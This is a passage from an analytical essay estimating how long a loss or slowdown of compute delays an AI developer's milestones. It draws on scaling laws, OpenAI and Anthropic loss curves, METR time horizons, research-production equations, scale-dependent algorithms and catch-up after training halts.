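That calculation gives the new algorithms the benefit of the larger run. Davidson's alternative is to train the new algorithms with only the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. In the example, the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, so the gain is a factor of 2.5. Davidson was interested in whether AI could improve itself explosively on a fixed supply of chips, but a developer whose compute has stopped growing also has a fixed supply. For such a developer, the first figure gives 0.52 OOMs a year and a delay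 of 1.9 years for each OOM lost, while the second gives 0.40 OOMs a year and a delay of 2.5 years. Davidson urges labs to publish both figures, which could settle how large the difference is.

### From falling loss to growing effective compute

Pretraining loss can be used to measure compute and algorithms together. Pachocki released OpenAI's record of it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), hoping that developers would adopt loss as a shared measure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to this record, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In their fit, loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open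 AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

A loss that falls seven times as fast does not by itself tell us how fast effective compute grew. The scaling law from the first section supplies the link, with effective compute in place of training compute:

loss removed by the next OOM = (L − L0) × (1 − 10^(-a))

growth in OOMs a year = fall in loss per year ÷ loss removed by the next OOM

For OpenAI's test data, the floor L0 reflects choices in the code, such as variable names, that no model could predict with certainty. Nobody knows its value. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the difficulties that Pachocki himself raised.

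GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in early 2023, so three years at the slow rate lower it to roughly 0.85 at the break. With the illustrative exponent a = 0.05, each OOM removes 11% of the loss above the floor.

| Assumed floor L0 | Loss above the floor | Loss removed by the next OOM | Growth before the break (OOMs a year) | Growth after the break (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.092 | 0.24 | 1.7 |
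| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.049 | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.027 | 0.81 | 5.7 |

The same measurements are consistent with growth of 1.7 or 5.7 OOMs a year, depending on the assumed floor for the loss, so a tenfold shortfall in compute would mean a delay of seven months or two months. A higher floor leaves less reducible loss, so each further reduction takes more compute, and the same fall in loss implies more growth.

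The table exaggerates the range somewhat because it keeps the exponent fixed. Curves fitted to real models must pass through the same points, so a higher floor comes with a larger exponent. With a floor of 0.60 and an exponent of 0.15, the next OOM removes 0.073 of loss, and growth after the break is 2.1 OOMs a year instead of 5.7. A forecaster needs to know how much loss one more OOM removes at the current frontier. OpenAI can measure this by training a series of models with the same method, but outsiders have to guess.

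The floor also limits how long the new trend can last. If the floor is 0.60, a steady fall of 0.156 a year would reach it in the autumn of 2027, which would require unlimited compute. Under the scaling law, loss falls a little less each year when effective compute grows steadily. A straight-line fall in loss therefore implies that the growth of effective compute is accelerating, and extending the line assumes that it will keep accelerating.

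Even a perfect conversion would not show how much of the growth came from algorithms, because OpenAI did not publish its training FLOP. Suppose effective compute grew by 1.7 OOMs a year after the break. Algorithms contributed 1.0 OOM of that if training compute grew fivefold a year, but 0.4 if it grew twentyfold. A developer whose compute stops growing keeps only the algorithmic part, so losing one OOM would delay it by one year in the first case and by two and a half years in the second.

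The data may also be flawed. thezvi notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The 2024 change in tokenization could have hidden progress in the flat years, but it could hardly have caused a break in 2026.

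Anthropic's loss, which Kaplan published on December 4, 2026, also falls over time, like OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's decline seems to have sped up in 2026 too, but less clearly. OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling, so part of the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve comes from its slow start. The two companies use different test data, so their slopes are not directly comparable.

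### Growth inferred from finished models

Unlike loss, measurements of finished models include the gains from reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's data, the best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 144.6 at the end of March 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 158.6 in early March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Pro, or about 15 points a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, notes that the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon had fallen from seven months in the first estimate to about three and a half months for models from 2025. This raised the yearly growth in the time horizon from 3.3-fold to about tenfold.

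These growth rates can be converted very roughly into OOMs of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues found that one OOM multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. Growth of 3.3-fold a year then corresponds to 1.2 OOMs a year, almost exactly the sum of the older estimates for compute and algorithms, while tenfold growth corresponds to 2.2. The capabilities index gives a similar figure to the latter. If 5 points equal one doubling of the horizon, an OOM is worth about 7.5 points, so 15 points a year is 2.0 OOMs. The older estimates therefore leave out about one OOM a year of recent progress, and a forecaster has to decide whether that extra progress will continue.

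Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of four measures of AI ability, then checked how well each curve predicted later models. Three of the measures had sped up, namely the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. Two straight lines described all three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

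Progress on the fourth measure, built from the WeirdML benchmark, had not sped up. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It also could not determine the current rate, because several kinds of accelerating curve fit each series about equally well.

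METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in the fall of 2026, found that scores on the company's internal version of the capabilities index were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, notes that the public report leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely almost entirely on the company's own model scores.

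### Competing explanations of the speed-up

One explanation is that AI now does much of the research. Anthropic's staff informally reported that internal tools made them twelve times as productive, and progress might double if other bottlenecks absorb most of that gain. If this is right, and the AI systems keep doing research after the cut, the divisor stays high. Suppose AI has doubled the rate of algorithmic progress from 0.48 to 0.95 OOMs a year. A developer that loses one OOM of compute, and whose compute then stays flat, is delayed by 1.05 years instead of 2.1. According to Lorica, OpenAI scientist Pachocki thinks a further burst of advances in training algorithms could arrive as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work.

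O'Shei objects that faster engineers still have to wait for experiments. A team may write a test in an hour instead of a day, but the test takes just as long to run on the same chips. On this view, using AI to speed up research makes progress more dependent on compute, and a cut in the compute available for experiments would also remove much of the speed-up.

There is a more mundane explanation for OpenAI's loss curve. LessWrong forum user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. By then OpenAI also had far more compute than it had used for its last successful pretraining run. It could fix its problems, apply two years of ordinary improvements together, and follow with a few progressively larger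 runs, some perhaps overlapping. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be enough, since outsiders estimate that a very large run takes three to four months.

If this account is right, the recent slope partly reflects a backlog that OpenAI can use only once, and the right rate for the years ahead would be closer to the average over the whole period. METR's two lines fall by a total of just under 0.19 from the end of 2022 to November 2026, or about 0.05 a year, which is less than a third of the recent slope. A forecaster who divided by the recent rate would therefore understate the delay by a factor of three. The comparison with Anthropic supports this account, because Anthropic's curve bends more gently, as expected for a lab that had kept improving its pretraining.

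A backlog cannot easily explain Anthropic's scores. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes large-scale reinforcement learning as the explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. In both cases, progress was fairly steady before and after the change. Nobody credited AI agents with the first speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough, so nostalgebraist questions whether the second needs a different cause.

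In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and found that a jump when the company moved to its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well. The jump shouldn't count toward the divisor, because it came from moving to a larger kind of model, which a developer that has just lost compute can't do again.

How much reinforcement learning can add to later growth depends on why it has helped so far. If it helped because developers expanded it from almost nothing, the gain will run out. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of a fixed amount of training compute gets fifty times as much of it, or 1.7 OOMs. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as total compute, and a cut to the total shrinks it. But if developers are still learning how to do reinforcement learning better,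 progress can continue on a smaller compute budget. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

Reinforcement learning can't explain the break in OpenAI's loss, because developers measure loss before that stage begins. Faster AI research could explain both the loss and the scores, but then both should show a break at about the same time. METR finds no break in early 2026 in either Epoch AI's index or its own. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis. OpenAI's o3 fits it, with about the same loss as GPT-4o but far higher scores.

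The simplest explanation for all of this is a backlog at OpenAI and reinforcement learning at both companies, with some help from AI research that outsiders cannot yet measure. A forecaster who accepts this explanation should adjust the sevenfold or 1.9-fold speed-up before using it in the divisor.

### Delay per order of magnitude lost

The next table applies the basic formula using growth rates from the estimates above. Each row assumes that growth continues at the stated rate after the cut.

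| What continues after the cut | Remaining growth (OOMs a year) | Delay for a tenfold loss (years) | Delay for a halving (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only, at Patel and Han's small-scale rate | 0.275 | 3.6 | 13 |
| Algorithms only, threefold a year | 0.48 | 2.1 | 8 |
| Algorithms threefold, compute 2.9-fold | 0.93 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Algorithms threefold, compute fivefold | 1.18 | 0.85 | 3 |
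| Recent growth of the time horizon | 2.2 | 0.45 | 2 |

The delay for a tenfold loss runs from five months to more than three and a half years. Much of that range depends on what happens to the developer, so a forecaster who finds that out can narrow it. The lower three rows don't apply if a credit squeeze has stopped the developer from buying chips at all, and the top two don't apply if it lost one data center and its other projects are on schedule. The last row is the most doubtful for a developer short of compute, since it assumes that reinforcement learning keeps adding as much as it did while developers were rapidly expanding it.

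### Why uncertainty lengthens the average delay

After narrowing the range, a forecaster will still have several plausible rates. Suppose 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 OOMs a year seem equally likely. At the average rate of 0.8, a shortfall of one OOM means a delay of 1.25 years. But the delays at the three rates are 2.5, 1.25 and 0.83 years, which average 1.53 years.

The difference arises because the rate is in the denominator. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.4 adds 1.25 years to the delay, while raising it from 0.8 to 1.2 saves only 0.42, so errors of the same size in the rate don't cancel out in the delay. This is an example of Jensen's inequality. Because 1/g curves upward, its average over the three rates is higher than its value at their average. The single rate that gives the expected delay is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0.65.

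Very low growth rates can greatly increase the average delay, even when they are unlikely. If the forecaster adds a 10% chance that growth falls to 0.1 OOMs a year, the delay in that case is ten years and the average over all four cases rises to 2.4 years. The median stays at 1.25 years, so a forecast of the delay should give a median and a range. The average is the right number for someone whose costs rise in proportion to the delay, such as a company paying interest every month, but it depends heavily on the probability of the worst case, which is the hardest thing to estimate.

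A large shortfall is also likely to be followed by slower growth, because the credit squeeze that causes the shortfall also slows the growth that follows. Suppose that in a mild case the developer loses 0.3 OOMs and then grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, a delay of three months. In an equally likely severe case, it loses 1 OOM and then grows by 0.4 OOMs a year, a delay of two and a half years. The average delay is 1.4 years, but dividing the average shortfall of 0.65 OOMs by the average growth of 0.8 OOMs a year gives only 0.8 years. It is therefore better to calculate the delay in each scenario before averaging.

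## When less compute also slows algorithmic progress

The calculations so far generously assume that a developer that loses compute still improves its algorithms threefold a year. Researchers find better algorithms largely by training trial models and comparing them, which also takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took 90%. A developer whose compute budget halves will probably run fewer experiments, so its algorithms will also fall behind the baseline path.

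How much this adds to the delay depends on how strongly research responds to compute, which nobody has measured well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker worked out the extreme case, in which compute is the only input to research.

### An equation for finding better algorithms

Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1-β) · E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor that turns training compute into effective compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is research compute, and the exponent λ sets how much faster research goes with more of it. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times the research compute doubles the speed.

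The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed research budget would improve algorithms by the same percentage every year. With β above zero, that percentage shrinks as algorithms get better. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists find this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken more and more research.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

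growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. E^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of research compute, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A, so in the steady state:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If algorithms improve faster than this for a while, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows again. If they improve more slowly, progress speeds up.

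Suppose the developer in the running example increases its research compute fivefold a year, as it does its training compute. If its algorithms improve threefold a year, then λ/β is 0.48 / 0.70, or 0.68. On this view, algorithms have improved at a steady rate only because developers spent more and more compute on problems that were getting harder.

### Reworking the running example

In the earlier slowdown, growth in training compute fell from fivefold to twofold a year. If research compute slows in the same way, algorithms gain 0.68 × 0.30 = 0.21 OOMs a year instead of 0.48. Effective compute then grows by 0.51 OOMs a year. The milestone 3 OOMs away takes 5.9 years instead of 2.55, so the delay is about 3.4 years, compared with 1.3 years if algorithmic progress doesn't slow.

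A lasting tenfold cut also causes a longer delay. In the steady state, A is proportional to E^(λ/β), so a developer with a tenth of the research compute it planned eventually has algorithms 0.68 OOMs behind the baseline path. Adding the lost OOM of training compute brings the shortfall to 1.68 OOMs. Dividing by 1.18 OOMs a year gives a delay of 1.43 years instead of 0.85.

Dividing one OOM by the growth of compute alone, 0.70 OOMs a year, gives the same number. This calculation is wrong when algorithms improve independently of compute, because their progress makes up part of the shortfall. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, it makes up none of the shortfall by itself, so the delay equals the time the developer's compute takes to recover.

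These figures describe the steady state, which algorithms take time to reach after a cut. On the day of the cut, the developer still has its old algorithms, and it falls behind gradually as it misses the results of experiments it could not run. The equation has an exact solution once β is known. With β = 1, chosen for illustration, the tenfold cut causes a delay of 1.2 years for a milestone that was due immediately, 1.3 years for one due a year later, and 1.4 years for one due two years later.

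For the slowdown, the exact delay is 2.7 years with β = 1 and 3.0 years with β = 2, compared with 3.4 years from the steady-state formula. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the adjustment because half of it happens within months when compute grows as fast as it has been. But at the slower growth rate in the example, half of the adjustment takes about a year and a half if β = 1, so the steady-state formula somewhat overstates the delay for milestones two or three years away.

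The equation matters most when compute stops growing. A developer that would have reached a milestone 1 OOM away in 0.85 years then needs 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency still triples every year. With β = 1 and flat research compute, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency halves each time efficiency doubles, and the developer needs 8.2 years.

A developer can shorten the delay by choosing what to cut. Suppose it divides its R&D compute as OpenAI did in 2024, and its budget halves. Halving both training and experiments leads to an eventual delay of about five months. Keeping training runs at full size and cutting experiments from 90% of the old budget to 40% reduces that delay to about two and a half months.

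That result also casts some doubt on the equation. With λ/β at 0.68, a developer that only wanted the most capable model in the long run would use about 59% of its R&D compute for final training runs, far more than 10%. Either experiments are worth more to developers than the equation implies, or something else limits the size of final runs, such as the cost of serving a very large model to customers.

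### From compute growth to time horizons

To apply the equation to METR's time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues added two observations. The time horizon had grown at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025. So had OpenAI's R&D compute, which they reconstructed from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. If training and research compute both grow in step with total R&D compute, then:

growth of time horizon = slope × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

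The slope is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If the slope and λ/β are constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. If algorithms instead kept improving at their old pace, halving compute growth in the running example would reduce effective compute growth by only 30%.

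The authors tested whether the slope is constant on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models described earlier. If it is, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same rate in both families. They fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate intercept for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the intercepts (R² = 0.906).

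The points leveled off at the top, perhaps because Meta had trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. Adjusting for how well each run had divided its compute raised the R² to 0.949. The line fits fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

This test supports only the link from training compute to time horizon. It can't show that algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does, because the algorithms within each family never change. That part of the result rests on the assumption that compute is the only input to research, which the paper calls contestable. The trends from 2019 to 2025 can't settle the question either, because compute, staff and algorithms all grew steadily together, and the trends would look much the same whichever one was driving progress.

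### The forecast and what has happened since

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate and that chips would keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, the milestone of one-month tasks at 50% success moves from 2029 to 2033, and the milestone for the same tasks at 80% success is delayed by seven years.

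The harder milestone slips more because more of the progress toward it has to be made during the slowdown. Suppose the slowdown in the running example starts two years from now and also affects algorithms, so that all remaining progress takes 2.3 times as long. A milestone due in 2.55 years at 50% success has 0.55 years left when the slowdown begins, so it slips by 0.7 years.

At 80% success, a model's horizon is about a fifth as long. Reaching the same task length therefore takes roughly another 1.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, so without the slowdown the milestone would arrive in 3.9 years. Almost half of that period comes after the slowdown begins, and the resulting delay is 2.5 years.

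Diminishing returns to compute also lengthen the delay. In the earlier example with the Epoch Capabilities Index, they raised it from 1.0 to 1.5 years. If algorithmic progress also slows, they raise it from 2.6 to 4.0 years. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main forecast as a lower limit on the delay if returns diminish, and as an upper limit if returns increase.

Since then, time horizons have grown faster than even the forecast's no-slowdown scenario assumed. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 196 days over the whole period since 2019, which means growth of about sevenfold a year instead of 3.6-fold. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, compute would have had to grow by 1.5 times as many OOMs per year to match.

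There is little sign that compute growth sped up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers, after studying Anthropic for eleven weeks, were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's speed-up. The ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, which the forecast holds fixed, has evidently changed.

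This undermines the 2033 date. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.8 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would reach a working month in the autumn of 2027, so a slowdown that began in 2028 would come too late to delay that milestone. The models' current progress is hard to check because METR has few tasks left that the latest ones fail, and Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

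The prediction about slowdowns is still untested, because compute growth has not slowed. The delay for a developer that loses compute depends on whether the new, faster algorithmic progress would slow too. The previous section estimated that this progress adds about one OOM a year to the older estimates. The slowdown in the running example delays the milestone by 0.6 years if that extra OOM a year continues regardless, and by 1.8 years if it shrinks in proportion to compute growth.

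### How much research depends on compute

Research also depends on people, so in an appendix Whitfill and colleagues replace research compute, E, with E^(1-α) · L^α, where L is the number of researchers. If α = 0.67 and λ/β = 0.95, as earlier estimated for OpenAI, and staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The change is small partly because staff were growing slowly, so continued hiring would add little algorithmic progress during a compute slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier developers grow two- to threefold a year. With the appendix's values for α and λ/β, staff in the running example would have to grow 2.5-fold a year to produce threefold algorithmic progress. If hiring continued at that rate, the slowdown would delay the milestone by 2.0 years instead of 3.4. But a developer that can't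 afford chips may not be able to hire either. Whitfill and colleagues point out that the original result holds if staff growth slows along with compute growth.

Economists call the percentage change in research effort from a 1% change in compute an elasticity. Several other estimates exist:

- Some forecasters, drawing on interviews and surveys, think that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. That is an elasticity of 0.40.
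- Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labor, from a model by Ryan Greenblatt.
- Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes 0.50, so that four times the research compute doubles the pace of progress.

Spending can also be used to estimate the elasticities. A company that spends its research budget well gets about the same benefit from the last dollar on staff as from the last dollar on chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's elasticity then equals its share of the budget. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If research budgets divide the same way, the elasticity for compute is about two thirds. The value Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI gives almost the reverse, two thirds for staff and one third for compute.

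A forecaster also needs the return to research, which is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve for each 1% of extra research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at roughly 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling every year. With a return of 1, the forecaster can use the elasticities above without adjustment. The table assumes that staff and other inputs keep growing as planned.

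| Eventual change in algorithmic efficiency per 1% of research compute | Eventual delay from a lasting tenfold cut (years) | Delay from the slowdown, milestone 3 OOMs away (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (basic formula) | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 0.31% (appendix by Whitfill and colleagues, with staff) | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.40% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.50% (Gan) | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.68% (compute as the only input) | 1.4 | 3.4 |

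The delay from the one-off cut varies by only about seven months with the elasticity, because most of it comes from the lost training compute, while the delay from the slowdown varies by two years. The elasticity therefore matters more when forecasting the effect of a long period of slow growth than when estimating the effect of a single cut.

All these estimates assume that compute and labor can partly replace each other. But if every idea needs an experiment of a certain size, extra researchers are of little use without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure how easily compute and labor replace each other, based on changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

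AI systems now supply some of the labor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tentatively attributed 80% of the company's recent speed-up, roughly a doubling, to AI assistance. Lorica reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies.

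Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. If compute were the only limit on research, more labor could not have doubled the pace while compute kept growing at its old rate. Davidson still thinks a compute shortage could slow research later, once labor has grown much more.

Tadepalli doubts that labor accounted for so much of the speed-up. When AI makes researchers more productive, each experiment becomes more valuable, so the company has a strong incentive to give research more compute. If labor and compute grew by the same factor, labor with an elasticity of 0.55 would account for 55% of the resulting gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 would attribute 44% of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

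Faster engineering also seems to speed up AI progress only slightly. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that engineering had sped up by a factor of 1.6, but overall AI progress by a factor of only about 1.15.

AI labor also needs chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a shortage, these systems compete with experiments for hardware. A developer also can't count on making up for lost experiments by running more AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run.

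The middle rows of the table seem the best guide for a developer that loses compute but keeps its staff and AI tools. The first row ignores experiments, and the last is hard to reconcile with the speed-up at Anthropic. The last row is still reasonable for a developer that must cut hiring, experiments and AI labor together.

The slowdown also depends on whether other developers lose compute. A developer that runs short alone can still learn from its rivals' papers, products and former employees. In Gan's model, a country six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress this way. Gan derived that figure from assumptions about the race rather than measurements, but it shows how much others' ideas could matter. If credit tightens for the whole industry, rivals produce fewer new ideas to learn from.

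### Algorithms that pay off only in large runs

Less compute can also reduce the value of algorithms a developer already has, because some algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. In the terms of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, these scale-dependent algorithms steepen the line relating ability to the logarithm of compute, rather than shifting it upward. A developer that has to shrink its training runs therefore loses part of their benefit immediately, even before it runs fewer experiments.

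In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that most past progress in pretraining may have been of this kind. They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and undid improvements researchers had made since 2017. Individually, most of these changes had saved less than half the compute. Together they gave about the same gain at every scale tested.

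The Transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew as the loss target got harder. Before 2017, many language models used an older design called the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves for both designs to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for 2023, gives an estimated gain of 352 times from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer.

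A second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training data. Developers had followed a 2020 rule that made large models too big for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this gave a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale, and all the other improvements counted gave 2.6. Multiplied by the first scale-dependent gain, these make a total of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total in OOMs. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only a factor of about 20.

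These figures give a rough idea of how much algorithmic progress came from larger runs. The two scales differ by 6.1 OOMs and the gains by 2.2 OOMs, so each tenfold increase in compute added about 0.36 OOMs of measured algorithmic progress. For a developer whose training compute grows by 0.70 OOMs a year, larger runs would therefore add 0.25 OOMs of progress a year, about half of the 0.48 in the running example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which used an earlier version of the paper, similarly found that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew and about every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 FLOP.

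If the same pattern holds today, a tenfold cut in training compute reduces effective compute by 1.36 OOMs, so the delay is 1.16 years instead of 0.85. The slowdown would then delay the milestone 3 OOMs away by 2.2 years instead of 1.3. Keeping up the experiments would not prevent this loss, because it comes from the size of the training run.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the precise numbers make it seem. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the authors extrapolated their curves by several orders of magnitude to reach 2023. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), considered whether new algorithms made the scaling curve steeper and found the effect negligible, but it relied on published models from different years. In such data, the gains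 from ever larger runs on a single steeper curve can look very much like a steady stream of new inventions.

The main gain in the experiments also came from one change, which the industry finished making years ago. A developer in 2026 needs to know whether the newest methods depend on scale too. Forethought describes two studies of the mixture-of-experts design. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grew with compute.

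Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale as well, since a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before developers can reward the successes. Forethought considers this likely but finds no conclusive evidence. Strict filtering of training data may instead help more at smaller scales. Forethought cites a study in which not filtering at all worked best when there was enough compute. A developer forced to shrink its training runs could therefore recover a little of the loss by filtering its data more strictly.

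Scale-dependent algorithms are also harder to discover without large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that would excel in a large run may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small one. A developer short of compute might test such a method and discard it.

Cunningham and colleagues give a reason for more optimism. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute stayed scarce for years, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as academic laboratories already do. The search would take time, so it would help more with a distant milestone than with one due next year.

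Simply adding the loss from smaller runs to the loss from fewer experiments can count the same progress twice, because both estimates draw on the same 0.48 OOMs of yearly algorithmic progress. If larger runs account for 0.25 OOMs, experiments, researchers and AI labor can account for only the remaining 0.23. Even if all algorithmic progress depended on growing compute, whether through larger runs or more experiments, the tenfold cut would delay milestones by 1.43 years and the slowdown would delay them by 3.4 years.

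## Pauses and sudden cuts: how much lost time is made up

Some shortfalls end, for example when lenders come back, a government lifts a limit, or a company starts a postponed training run. The developer may then progress faster than it otherwise would have at the same level of ability, because chips or ideas accumulated in the meantime. This effect, called catch-up, can make the delay much shorter than the interruption.

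AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. In one, a lab that resumes large training runs returns to the curve it would have been on, so the pause causes no lasting delay. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a six-month pause makes every later milestone six months late. The basic formula gives the second result if the growth rate is the same before and after the pause, because the developer needs six months to replace six months of missed growth. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. Much depends on what continues during the pause.

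### A full halt

A developer might stop all research and training for a while but keep receiving new chips. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, explains how a government could order such a halt by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for customers. The companies would still earn money to pay for chips. A little progress would continue, because staff could still find cheaper ways to run the models, and companies might stockpile training data for later use.

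Research capacity here means how fast the developer could progress at a given level of ability. If capacity is 1 at date zero and grows at a continuous rate γ, it equals e^(γt) at date t. The amount of research done is the area under that curve.

1. On the baseline path, the developer has done (e^(γt) − 1)/γ of research by date t, when the milestone is due.
2. A halt that starts at date z and lasts δ years removes the research that would have happened between z and z + δ. That amount is e^(γz) × (e^(γδ) − 1)/γ.
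3. The milestone takes the same total research on both paths, so the developer has to replace the missing amount after date t. If this takes D years, then e^(γ(t+D)) − e^(γt) = e^(γz) × (e^(γδ) − 1).
4. Dividing by e^(γt) and taking logarithms gives the delay:

D = (1/γ) × ln(1 + e^(-γ(t-z)) × (e^(γδ) − 1))

If capacity doubles every year, γ is ln 2, or 0.693. For a halt of 1.5 months, e^(γδ) − 1 is 0.0905. If the milestone was due 12 months after the halt began, e^(-γ(t-z)) is one half, so the delay is ln(1.045)/0.693 = 0.064 years, or about 0.8 months. The developer makes up almost half the lost time because, a year later, it does twice as much research per month as it did when the halt began.

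The next table gives the delay in months for other cases, with capacity still doubling every year.

| Length of halt | Milestone due at once | Due 6 months after the halt begins | Due after 12 months | Due after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 months | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 3.9 |

For a short halt, the remaining delay roughly halves each time research capacity doubles. If capacity does not grow, every milestone is late by the full length of the halt.

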